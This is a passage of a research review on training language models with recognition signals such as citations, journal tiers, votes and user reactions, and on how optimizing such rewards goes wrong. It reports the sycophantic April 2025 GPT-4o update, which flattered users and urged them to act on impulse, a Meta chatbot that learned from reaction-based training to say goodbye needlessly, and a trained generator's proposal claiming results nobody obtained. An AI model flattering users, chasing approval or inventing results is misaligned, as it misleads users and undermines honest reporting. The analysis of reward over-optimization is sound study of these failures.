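Suppose the generator writes four ideas, A, B, C and D, which makes six comparisons. A beats all the others, B beats C and D, and C beats D. Each idea's reward is the fraction of its comparisons that it wins, so A gets 1, B gets 2/3, C gets 1/3 and D gets 0. The training algorithm subtracts the average, 1/2, and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.37. This gives +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so the generator becomes much more likely to write ideas like A and much less likely to write ideas like D. The actual training used groups of eight ideas, with 28 comparisons per group.

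The average reward in a group is always 1/2, whether the ideas are all brilliant or all useless, so the reward doesn't measure whether any of them is worth pursuing. The generator learns only to produce ideas that the judge ranks above its other attempts.

Tong and colleagues tested the generator by having three general models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) compare its ideas with those of the same generator before training. On 200 papers, the larger of two trained generators won 81.5 percent of the comparisons by majority vote. A generator trained with a judge that had never learned from citations won 73.0 percent. A generator that hadn't improved would win about 50 percent, so citations added 8.5 of the 31.5 points of improvement. With papers from later in 2025, the win rates were 83.0 and 70.5 percent, so citations added 12.5 points. Most of the improvement seems to come from optimizing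 against a language model's choices, whether or not that model has learned from citations.

The evaluation also closely resembles the training. The panel and the judge received the same prompt, asking which of two ideas would get more citations if both papers came out at the same time. If language models share a tendency to overrate a certain kind of abstract, the generator could learn to write that kind, and the panel would favor it. The panel did pick the more cited paper 84.4 percent of the time on real papers. But real abstracts usually describe work that someone has done, so this accuracy may not carry over to proposed ideas, whose abstracts can include any claim.

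Tong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that nobody carried out any of the ideas. Their results show that training on citations helps a model write proposals that other models predict will be cited. Whether those proposals would lead to better research is still unknown.

### Journal rank in eight social sciences

*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) uses a different record of esteem, the rank of the journal that published an article. It sorts journals in eight fields into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. In management, for example, the *Academy of Management Journal* is rated exceptional and the *Journal of Managerial Psychology* limited.

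Gong and colleagues used a language model to condense each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words that left out its results, authors and journal. One pitch was for a study of whether applicants who list video gaming on their résumés seem less employable than those who list volleyball. They then trained models to predict the journal's tier from the pitch, using between 2,094 and 5,593 examples per field. The test articles came out after June 2025, with equal numbers from each tier, so guessing would score 25 percent.

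The best model in each field scored between 55.0 percent (public administration) and 85.5 percent (psychology). Before training, the same models had scored close to 25 percent. Training three models in all eight fields cost only about $80 in fees and took 72 hours of computing on a high-end chip.

Management was the only field in which people also took the test. The best trained model got 59.2 percent right. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members got 41.6 percent, and eleven leading general models averaged 31.1 percent. Gong and colleagues conclude that training recovers judgment "beyond both expert majority vote and the frontier reasoning baseline".

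### Predicting editors and judging ideas

The experts and the trained model did different tasks. Gong and colleagues asked the 48 experts to rate the quality of each idea, not to guess the journal, but marked them wrong if the rating didn't match the journal's tier. The model had learned from thousands of examples which pitches ended up in which tier.

Suppose a field has good and bad ideas, and its journals sort 80 percent of them correctly. A model that predicts the journals perfectly would score 100 percent on a test like this one, but it would be right about merit only 80 percent of the time. Now suppose an expert is right about merit 90 percent of the time and makes errors unrelated to the journals' errors. The expert would agree with the journals when both are right (0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 2 percent). The expert would therefore score only 74 percent,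 despite being a better judge of merit than the model.

Journals can also have good reasons to disagree with an expert about an idea. They consider the whole article, so a clever idea with poor data may end up in a minor journal. Gong and colleagues accept this and describe journal tier as a proxy for how a field evaluates work, not as a measure of an idea's true quality.

Experts can also lose points by using the scale differently. The test has 30 management pitches in each of four tiers. A strict editor could rank all 120 pitches in the same order as the journals do, but put 10 in the top tier, 20 in the second, 40 in the third and 50 in the last. Only 50 of the 120 ratings would match, or 42 percent, almost the same as the experts' actual score. Strictness like this may partly explain that score, though the real experts didn't rank the pitches perfectly. They agreed moderately on which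 ideas were better and hardly at all on which tier to put them in.

The experts also gave only about three ratings per pitch. Their vote tied on 31 of the 120 pitches, and Gong and colleagues left those out, so the experts' 41.6 percent covers only 89 pitches while the model's 59.2 percent covers all 120. More ratings might not have helped much, since a panel of 174 junior researchers gave about 21 per pitch and reached 40.8 percent. If the raters had been judging the same thing as the journals and making independent mistakes, that many ratings should have canceled out a good part of the error. People who rate ideas may apply different standards from journals that accept articles.

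A fairer test is to pick the better of two pitches, which doesn't require guessing where one tier ends and the next begins. A trained version of GPT-4.1 chose the pitch from the higher-ranked journal in 84.3 percent of 300 pairs, up from 76.0 percent before training. GPT-5.2 got 78.7 percent. The trained GPT-4.1 had beaten the best general model by 16 points on the four-tier test, but here it beat GPT-5.2 by less than six. So the general models were better at ordering the ideas than their four-tier scores suggest, and much of what GPT-4.1 learned in training was where journals draw the lines between tiers. No experts took this version of the test, so there is no evidence on whether the trained model would have beaten them.

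### Subjects that give the journal away

The trained models may also have learned which subjects appear in which journals. In psychology, where accuracy was highest, the limited tier includes journals on religion and spirituality, on reproduction and infancy, and on the Pacific Rim. The strong tier includes *Psychological Methods*. A model could place a pitch about prayer in the limited tier and one about a new statistical technique in the strong tier without assessing the quality of either idea. Subject could also indicate tier in other fields. Two of the ten limited journals in sociology cover tourism and hospitality, and several of the limited journals in finance are about accounting rather than finance.

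The results for economics fit this suspicion. The fair tier includes journals on health economics, population and economic history, and 37 of the 38 pitches that the best model labeled fair came from that tier. But the model recognized only 23 of the 50 pitches from the five leading journals, which cover the whole subject. The best ideas might be hard to recognize for other reasons, so this pattern isn't proof.

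Gong and colleagues reply that if surface clues were enough, untrained models would have done better than chance. This is not fully convincing, because an untrained model asked to rate an idea's contribution wouldn't be expected to mark down every study of farming. Training on the labels rewards this, since *Agricultural Economics* is in the limited tier. When Gong and colleagues named kinds of journals in the instructions, general models did use such clues, listing possible journals and matching pitches to them by topic and style. They still did worse than the trained models, and Gong and colleagues left these runs out of the main comparison. But a trained model could use the same clues without writing anything down.

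Other tests by Gong and colleagues don't settle the matter. When they cut each pitch to 40 to 60 words, the trained GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0 to 49.2 percent, so it didn't depend heavily on elaborate wording. It could still have relied on the subject, which even the short versions state. A smaller model's score fell from 57.5 to 33.3 percent. When the models trained on management were applied to the other seven fields, GPT-4.1 averaged 37.9 percent and the smaller models about 33 percent. A general sense of what makes a good idea should carry over better than that, so much of what the models learned must be specific to management and its journals.

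The models' confidence helped indicate when they were right about journals. In the 10 percent of cases where they were most confident, they were right 94.6 percent of the time on average. Gong and colleagues suggest letting the models handle such cases and sending the uncertain ones to human reviewers. But a model could be most confident when a paper's subject reveals the journal, and the system would then fast-track or reject ideas based on their topic.

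### Citations or journal rank

Gong and colleagues argue that journal rank is a better training signal than the citations Tong and colleagues used. They say citations build up over years, depend on the journal's prestige and the author's network, and aren't yet visible to reviewers deciding whether an idea deserves attention. A journal's decision, however, reflects what the field's gatekeepers thought when the work was new. Individual reviewers are unreliable, but Gong and colleagues believe that thousands of decisions over decades add up to a consistent standard.

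The evidence on honors supports part of this case. The citations a paper collects after its author wins a major honor may result partly from the honor, but later events can't affect a decision made before publication.

But that decision can still reflect the author's existing fame. Editors usually know who wrote a manuscript, and in the experiment with the laureate and the novice, the name alone changed many reviewers' recommendations. A journal's tier also shows only where an article ended up. An article in a limited journal may have been rejected by three better ones or never sent to them.

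Citations also influence journal rank. In seven of the eight fields, Gong and colleagues checked their experts' tiers against outside evidence that included the journals' citation statistics, so a journal whose articles attract many citations is more likely to be in a high tier. Every article in a journal gets the same label, whereas citation counts allow a good article in a minor journal to do well.

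Which signal is better depends on the purpose. Journal rank is closer to what editors and reviewers reward, while citations are closer to what later researchers use or notice. These can differ. For example, reviewers' scores for papers accepted to NeurIPS in 2014 barely predicted later citations. Both signals also pool many people's choices, so Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* that such signals don't capture any one researcher's taste.

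Combining citations, journal prestige and other signals into one score doesn't remove their biases. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores papers in six fields on seven measures and tests whether language models can reproduce the scores. Citations make up 29.5 percent of the total and journal prestige 15.3 percent. Another 10.1 percent depends on how many authors a paper has and how many countries they come from, so a large international team gets a higher "taste" score than one person with the same idea.

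Gao and colleagues derived these weights from how well each measure predicted citations and journal prestige in 998 papers on quantum physics, then applied them to fields as different as medicine and finance. In their data, the other six measures explained 74 percent of the variation in citation scores but only 17 percent of the variation in journal prestige. This suggests that journal prestige carries separate information, as Gong and colleagues would expect, though it could also be mostly noise. The 74 percent is probably too high, because one of the six measures counts certain citations. A model that does well on this benchmark has learned to predict a mixture of recognition records, but doing well on it doesn't show whether the model recognizes merit.

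### Ideas for the same research goal

*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, raises a different objection to the citation pairs. The two papers in a pair usually have different goals, so the judge can learn to prefer popular topics or abstracts that report impressive results. A pair also records only which paper has more citations, so 20 citations against 10 counts the same as 2,000 against 10.

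Kale and colleagues used a language model to extract a research goal and an idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers. They divided each paper's citations by its age in years and sorted the papers into five levels, from almost no citations to 40 or more a year. Their reward model predicts the level from the goal and the idea. It predicted the exact level 48.0 percent of the time, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5, and was within one level 90.6 percent of the time.

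This solves only part of the problem. When the reward model scores several ideas for one goal, the goal's popularity no longer matters because all the ideas share it. But the model's training data come from papers with different goals, and Kale and colleagues adjusted citations for age but not for subfield, whereas Tong and colleagues compared papers only within a narrow subject. The new reward model can therefore learn that methods from a crowded subfield earn high scores, and then favor any idea that uses them.

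Kale and colleagues trained an idea generator against this reward model and had three general models judge whether each idea would have an impact relative to the real paper's idea. The share that passed by majority vote rose from 30.66 percent before training to 51.66 percent afterwards. All three models rated the trained generator higher, but GPT-4.1 passed 81.8 percent of its ideas and GPT-5.1 only 19.9 percent, so the improvement is more credible than any estimate of how many ideas are good.

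Before training the generator against the reward model, Kale and colleagues taught it to imitate the ideas in real papers. This unexpectedly lowered its pass rate by majority vote to 26.61 percent. The ideas may really have been worse, since imitation can be clumsy, but the judging models may also be more likely to pass ideas with features that real research ideas often lack.

One of the published examples shows what such features might be. The goal was to help face-recognition systems detect fake faces. The fully trained generator produced a proposal for a system with an acronym for a name and several named parts. The proposal included a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two test datasets, though nobody had built or tested the system. Kale and colleagues had tried to keep results out of their training data, and had criticized citation pairs because a judge might respond to the phrasing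 of results in abstracts. In explaining why the idea passed, they praise its specific technical design and don't mention the invented result, so it isn't clear whether that claim helped.

### Checking ideas without asking which will be cited

All these idea generators depend on language models for their evaluation. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that such models disagree with experts about novelty and accept unsound ideas. They propose comparing AI ideas with what researchers did next. They gave six language models the literature in four areas of computing up to the end of 2025 and compared the more than 90,000 resulting proposals with papers from 2026.

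The proposals matched the ideas in the new papers only 18 percent as well as those papers matched one another. They came closest on the problems and the reasons for studying them, and fell short on concrete methods. Publication is itself a form of recognition, so a proposal that matches no published paper could be original rather than bad. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to review proposals and real papers without knowing which was which. The proposals that shared no ideas with any human paper received the worst reviews. The models had no special training on citations or journal rank, so it is still unclear whether such training would help.

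Ideas can also be judged by carrying them out. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six leading models propose small experiments based on seven recent papers about language technology and rank them by promise. A separate AI system then attempted all 415 experiments, and three models assessed the results. The models' first choices were the most valuable experiment more often than random picks would have been, but Kanke could not show that they were better than choosing whichever experiment a model had written down first. The assessors were still language models, but they had experimental results to judge rather than only proposals.

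Experimental results can also replace esteem as the training signal. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) labels each pair of ideas by which one performed better on a standard test. An author's fame can't directly change such a label, though it may affect which ideas get tested. The approach works only where people agree on what to measure. There is no standard test for whether a study of gamers' job prospects is worth doing, and Gong and colleagues relied on journals for that kind of judgment.

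## Models trained on votes, likes and reactions

Votes and likes come from anyone who uses a website or an app, whereas citations and journal places come from people who work in a field. Developers can collect votes and likes by the million, but these signals can mislead a model in three ways. People may follow earlier votes, voters may be unlike the rest of the public, and people may approve of something at the time that they wouldn't endorse after thinking it over. Forums, chatbots and social media feeds have these problems to very different degrees.

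### Fifteen million pairs of forum answers

Developers have trained models on forum votes since at least 2021. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes training a model on pairs of Reddit comments, with the more upvoted comment treated as better, and on data from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The model then learned from a much smaller set of comparisons that people had made specifically for training.

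In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers. They scored each answer by subtracting its downvotes from its upvotes and adding one if the asker accepted it. Two answers to the same question could form a pair if their scores differed. For example, an answer with nine upvotes, two downvotes and the asker's acceptance scores 8, so it beats an unaccepted answer with seven upvotes and no downvotes. Without the acceptance, the two would tie and could not form a pair. The asker may be the only person who has tried the solution, so counting acceptance as a single vote probably throws away good evidence.

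Before choosing Stack Exchange, Wang and colleagues compared it with Reddit and Quora by training a model on 800,000 pairs from each. They tested the models on pairs of one verifiably correct answer and one wrong answer, so guessing would score 50 percent. The Stack Exchange model picked the correct answer 62.1 percent of the time, compared with 59.4 percent for Reddit and 57.7 percent for Quora. A model trained only on the mathematics site did about as well as the one trained on all of Stack Exchange, although the tests also covered programming and general knowledge. Stack Exchange probably did better partly because its voters can often check an answer by running the code or following the proof, so they rely less on first impressions.

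### Correct answers and matters of taste

With more training data, models of every size got better at rejecting answers that looked good but contained planted errors or didn't address the question. On questions that have a correct answer, the largest model, with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), improved on every test, while the smallest, with 1.5 billion, improved on none.

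These results are good evidence that votes carry information about quality, because most of the tests used known solutions or deliberate errors, rather than more votes, to judge the model. The vote-trained model was also a useful starting point for further training. When Wang and colleagues trained a large model on about 7,000 comparisons by expert raters, it picked the correct answer in 69.9 percent of mathematics pairs, or 77.2 percent if it had first been trained on forum votes.

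The vote-trained model sometimes did better than users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. In one example, a user preferred a supposed proof that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The claim is false, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. The model preferred the answer that gave this counterexample. Wang and colleagues picked the example themselves, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

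On questions with no correct answer, more training on votes didn't bring the models closer to raters' opinions, whether the raters were Chatbot Arena users, trained raters or GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspect that style is the reason, because raters often like long answers with many headings and lists, while the models relied less on such features as training went on. Early in training, the model picked the winning answer 82 percent of the time when the winner was the longer of the two, but only 57 percent when it was the shorter. Its accuracy on pairs with a shorter winner then rose steadily, and its accuracy on the other pairs didn't fall.

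Style can't be the whole explanation. Allowing for length and formatting barely changed the results for the trained raters, and more training still didn't bring the models closer to those raters' judgments. Stack Exchange voters, many of whom are programmers or mathematicians, may want different things from an answer than other people do, in which case collecting more votes from them won't close the gap.

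Wang and colleagues also tested whether a larger majority makes a pair of answers more informative for training. Pairs whose vote totals differed by only one or two trained models about as well as pairs that differed by 11 or more. If every extra vote were an independent judgment, the wide margins should have given much more reliable labels. The lack of a clear difference fits an information cascade, in which later voters follow earlier ones. But wide margins may also arise because a question is popular or one answer has had longer to collect votes.

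Developers could try to remove votes that look wrong. Wang and colleagues used an existing reward model to find the pairs where it disagreed with the voters, then trained a new model on those pairs alone. On questions with correct answers, the new model preferred the wrong answer about 64 percent of the time. They argue that such votes express real preferences, which filtering would replace with those built into the filter. This argument is reasonable for matters of taste, but a developer who wants correct answers has good reason to leave out votes that teach a model to prefer wrong ones. Filtering raised accuracy on questions with correct answers from 57.7 to 62.9 percent for the Quora model and from 62.1 to 64.1 percent for the Stack Exchange model.

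### Upvoted stories

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on short stories, which can't be wrong in the way a forum answer can. The stories came from a Reddit forum where users write fiction in response to a prompt. The training set had 43,827 pairs of stories, and the test set had 2,480 newer pairs.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove several distortions from the votes. An early story has more time to collect upvotes, so they kept a pair only if the story with more upvotes had appeared later. The winner was the longer story in 65 percent of the remaining pairs, perhaps because long stories take more time to write and so appear later. They therefore dropped pairs until winners were shorter as often as they were longer. They also required the gap in upvotes to be at least 25 percent of the winner's total.

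The rule about the gap gives some protection against people upvoting a story because others already have. In the randomized experiment on a news site, one extra upvote at the start raised a comment's final rating by 25 percent on average. If the effect were the same here, an early upvote would raise a story's total from 12 to 15. Its lead over an equally good story with 12 would be only 20 percent of its total, so the rule would exclude the pair. Some stories would gain more than the average, however, and the rule wouldn't exclude their pairs.

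The best trained models agreed with the votes on 78 percent of the test pairs, compared with 73 percent for the best general model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This shows only that the trained models had learned the forum's taste, so Fein and colleagues also tested them with independent readers. They had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and a trained reward model picked the best and worst. The 46 paid readers, from the United States and Britain, preferred the story rated best 57 percent of the time and the one rated worst 41 percent. Claude's choices between the stories matched the readers' no better than chance.

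The model had therefore learned something from the upvotes about what other readers enjoy. Its advantage is modest for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories, but setting the 57 percent beside the 78 percent understates it, because the 57 percent counts individual choices and an upvote total pools many readers. Leaving out ties, the readers chose the story the model rated best 58 percent of the time. If each of 11 readers had a 58 percent chance of preferring that story, the majority would prefer it about 71 percent of the time.

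The forum's voters are still one particular group of readers. Fein and colleagues cite reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and educated. They also read 50 of the pairs and found that the winning stories often had a twist, a joke or clever wordplay. Other readers may care less about these. The votes also don't record what readers thought later, and people who vote as soon as they finish reading may favor a punchline over a story they would remember for longer.

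Researchers still rely on these votes. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains new reward models on LitBench stories and also uses LitBench as one of seven tests of those models. If the forum overrates punchlines, a model that has learned to overrate them too will score well on that test.

### Hearts and farewells

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on users' reactions to the chatbot's own messages, whereas forum votes rate other people's writing. Users of Meta AI can press and hold a message to add a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction, and they do so for about one message in 1,000. Because they react in individual chats, they are unlikely to be copying other people's reactions.

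Han and colleagues trained a reward model to estimate the chance that a message would get a heart. They checked it against ten earlier versions of the chatbot that Meta had tested on users, and the versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in hearts. They then trained three new versions that differed only in how much weight the training gave to this score. The training also used separate scores for helpfulness and safety. Each new version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

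| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Messages with "bye" | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

Users gave more hearts. With the highest weight on hearts, the rate rose from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions and were more likely to end a conversation. In one case, the chatbot answered a user's greeting with a farewell. The version with the highest weight sometimes answered gibberish with repeated goodbyes.

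This habit came from the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. Users often added a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. They were probably reacting to the conversation as a whole, but training rewarded the farewell.

The helpfulness score, which came from a reward model trained on the choices of paid raters, fell by 0.25 with the highest weight. Han and colleagues describe this as a drop of 16 percent, but the percentage isn't meaningful because only differences between such scores have a meaning. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means a rater would prefer the original version's answer about 56 percent of the time, which is a noticeable but modest loss. More worryingly, Han and colleagues found that the reward model for hearts was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

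Users also gave hearts disproportionately in certain kinds of conversation, such as those in which they bonded with the chatbot or asked for help with personal writing. Suppose that 5 percent of messages come from companionship chats, and that 1.5 percent of those messages get a heart, compared with 0.026 percent of all others. The overall rate is then 0.1 percent, as at Meta, but three-quarters of the hearts come from companionship chats. A chatbot trained on these hearts would mostly learn to be a good companion, and would use the same manner when answering unrelated questions, such as those about taxes. In Meta's trial, the rate of hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat.

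Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they seemed to reflect lasting satisfaction. When the share of messages with a heart on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8 percent higher. This may be because people who already like chatbots both give more hearts and come back more often. Users can also come back without having decided, on reflection, that the chatbot has been good for them.

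### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI discovered a related problem only after releasing a model. On April 25, 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

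The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and probably made the sycophancy worse. But OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes, which involved memory and fresher data. Meta's trial is better evidence that training on approval changes a chatbot's manner, because only the weight on hearts differed between versions.

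OpenAI's review process didn't stop the update. The new model did well on the company's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two answers and how much they use the product. The trial measured much the same immediate approval that the training had rewarded, so it was likely to miss the model's sycophancy. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy either. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update. It later described that decision as the wrong call.

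Two days after the rollout, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began to restore the earlier version. It also changed how it reviews new models:

- Problems with a model's behavior can now block a launch even when user trials look good.
- The review includes tests for sycophancy and gives more weight to hands-on testing by experts.
- Volunteers may try some models before release.
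- Announcements of updates will explain known limitations.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It also acknowledged that a single default personality can't suit all 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week. Adding up their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would at best identify the personality that pleases most of the people who rate responses.

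### What Twitter amplified and what users wanted

Social media companies have been optimizing for users' reactions for much longer. Their algorithms rank posts largely by predicted engagement, which includes likes, replies and passive behavior such as lingering on a post. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts Twitter (now X) showed people with the posts they said they wanted.

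In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Users saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the user's political opponents (by 0.24). Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, also found that Twitter amplified emotional and toxic tweets. People might want angrier tweets than the accounts they follow usually post, so these findings alone don't show a fault in the algorithm.

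Milli and colleagues' survey suggests that engagement on Twitter doesn't show what users value, at least in politics. Users rated the algorithm's selection as a whole only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. But Twitter's randomized experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Inferring values from time spent would therefore suggest that users were happy with the political tweets the algorithm chose.

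Asking people what they want has its own problems. From roughly 20 tweets per user, Milli and colleagues selected the ten that the user said they wanted most. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, but mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility toward the user's opponents was about as common in both sets. People's stated preferences can therefore be partisan too, although the 20 tweets may have included few civil ones from opponents. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they judged each tweet quickly, without deep reflection.

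### Likes, reposts and replies

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the problem lies partly in which reactions the algorithm counts. In the study, 715 American users of X reported how important basic values, such as caring and tradition, were to them. A language model then identified the values expressed in the posts available to each user.

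Posts from accounts that users followed tended to express the users' own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 in both parties. Replies showed almost no correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), probably because people often reply to argue. Only 6.8 percent of the recorded reactions were replies, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, if every other reaction counted as one like, replies would make up about two-thirds of the total weight (6.8 × 27 = 184, against 93), and the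 algorithm would largely learn what provokes people.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that this could create a loop in which users argue with posts they dislike, the algorithm shows them more such posts, and they argue again. They didn't test this loop directly, and their data on individual reactions covered only 961 actions by 149 people. Neither they nor Milli and colleagues varied the like counts that users saw, so these studies can't show how much engagement came from people following the crowd.

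The most active users may also have too much influence on what everyone else sees. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment with a feed that ranked people lower if they posted extremely often. The feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. The researchers also designed it to favor constructive dialogue over toxic posts, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from ranking frequent posters lower.

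## What optimization does to a signal of esteem, and how the signal can be corrected

Small errors in a reward model's estimates of what people value do little harm if the model is used only for prediction. They do more harm when a developer uses the scores to choose among many outputs, because the highest-scoring outputs tend to be the ones whose value the model overestimates most.

Suppose a reward model gives each research proposal a reward equal to its merit plus its prominence, meaning everything other than merit that attracts esteem. Merit and prominence are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer generates 100 proposals and keeps the one with the highest reward.

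If the developer could see merit directly, the best of the 100 proposals would have an average merit of 2.51. Rewards vary more than merit does, with a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) = 1.41, so the highest of 100 rewards averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Merit and unwanted prominence contribute equally to that total, averaging 1.77 each. The developer therefore gets 71 percent of the merit they would get if they could see it directly.

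The loss grows if prominence varies more than merit. When prominence has a standard deviation of s, the winner's merit is 2.51 / √(1 + s²), and the winner's prominence is s² times that. With s = 2, merit falls to 1.12 and prominence rises to 4.49.

In real records, merit and prominence usually go together, which makes the loss smaller. If both have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has an average merit of 2.17. But that correlation reflects how people and works earned their fame in the past. A language model trained to maximize the reward can learn to write proposals that look prominent without the merit that used to accompany prominence.

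### Prominence with heavy tails

The bell curve is a favorable assumption because it makes extreme prominence almost impossible. In practice, a few works get thousands of times as many citations or book sales as the typical one. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

For example, suppose the chance that prominence exceeds x is 1/x², for any x above 1. A proposal of average merit then has a 1 in 400 chance of a reward above 20. A proposal two standard deviations better, with a merit of 2, needs a prominence of only 18, which has a chance of 1 in 324. The extra merit raises the chance of such a reward by just 23 percent. If prominence is normally distributed instead, the same extra merit makes a reward above 6 about 32,000 times as likely. A very high reward is therefore strong evidence of merit when prominence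 is normally distributed, but almost no evidence when prominence has a heavy tail.

| Distribution of prominence | Winner's merit, best of 100 | Winner's merit, best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No prominence (merit visible) | 2.51 | 3.85 |
| Normal | 1.77 | 2.72 |
| Exponential, standard deviation 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Heavy-tailed, 1/x² | 0.3 | 0.03 |

In the heavy-tailed case, searching a hundred times harder raises the winner's reward about tenfold but lowers the winner's merit. This over-optimization happens even though merit and prominence don't compete with each other. In the borderline exponential case, the winner's merit stays one standard deviation above average however hard the selection. The number of prizes per scientist follows a nearly exponential distribution, so a system that selected on prize counts might behave this way.

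Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error in a reward is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the required reward without limit returns the average true value to its level before selection. They also prove that true value can rise without limit if an independent error has a tail lighter than any exponential.

The usual penalty for moving away from a model's original behavior doesn't solve the problem. Developers typically measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely each output was before and after training. In the heavy-tailed example, one output in a million has a prominence above 1,000. A model that produces such outputs 1 percent of the time gains about 20 points of average reward and no merit, but the KL divergence is only 0.08, so the penalty is small. By comparison,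 moving a bell curve by one standard deviation gives a KL divergence of 0.5.

Whether this happens in practice depends on the reward model. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models. The scores of texts written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed, and when the researchers searched for texts with extreme scores, they found none high enough to exploit in this way. But those reward models were trained on comparisons of chatbot answers, so a model trained on raw citation counts might behave differently.

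Light tails are also not enough if luck and merit are related. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, luck has a standard deviation of 2 but affects only works within one standard deviation of average merit. All other works get exactly the reward they deserve. The highest rewards then go almost entirely to middling works with good luck, and stricter selection cannot raise the winners' average merit more than one standard deviation above the overall average. Similarly, in the music experiment, songs of middling quality moved furthest in the rankings.

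Developers can limit extreme rewards by using the logarithm of a citation count or by recording only which of two papers has more citations. Kale and colleagues criticized citation pairs for ignoring the size of the gap, but ignoring it also prevents one heavily cited paper from dominating the training. Neither method changes the papers' order, though. The paper with the most citations also has the highest logarithm, so someone who simply picks the top scorer still picks the same paper.

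### When training magnifies a bias

Choosing the best of 100 leaves the language model itself unchanged. Training it against the reward, which developers call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), does not. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this training makes an unwanted feature more common. Their starting point is the ideal result of training with a KL penalty:

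new probability of an output = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Here β is the strength of the training, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let g be 1 for outputs that have the feature and 0 for the rest. Then

change in the feature's share = Cov(g, exp(β × reward)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance across the outputs of the original model. When β is small, the condition becomes simpler. Training makes the feature more common if outputs that have it get a higher average reward than outputs that lack it.

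Suppose 10 percent of a model's proposals mention a famous laboratory, and that a mention always adds 0.5 to the reward, which nothing else affects. Training at strength β multiplies the odds of a mention by exp(0.5β). The share of proposals with a mention rises from 10 to 23 percent at β = 2, and to 69 percent at β = 6. A small bias in the reward therefore causes a large change in behavior if training is strong enough. If the original model never mentioned famous laboratories, the share would stay at zero.

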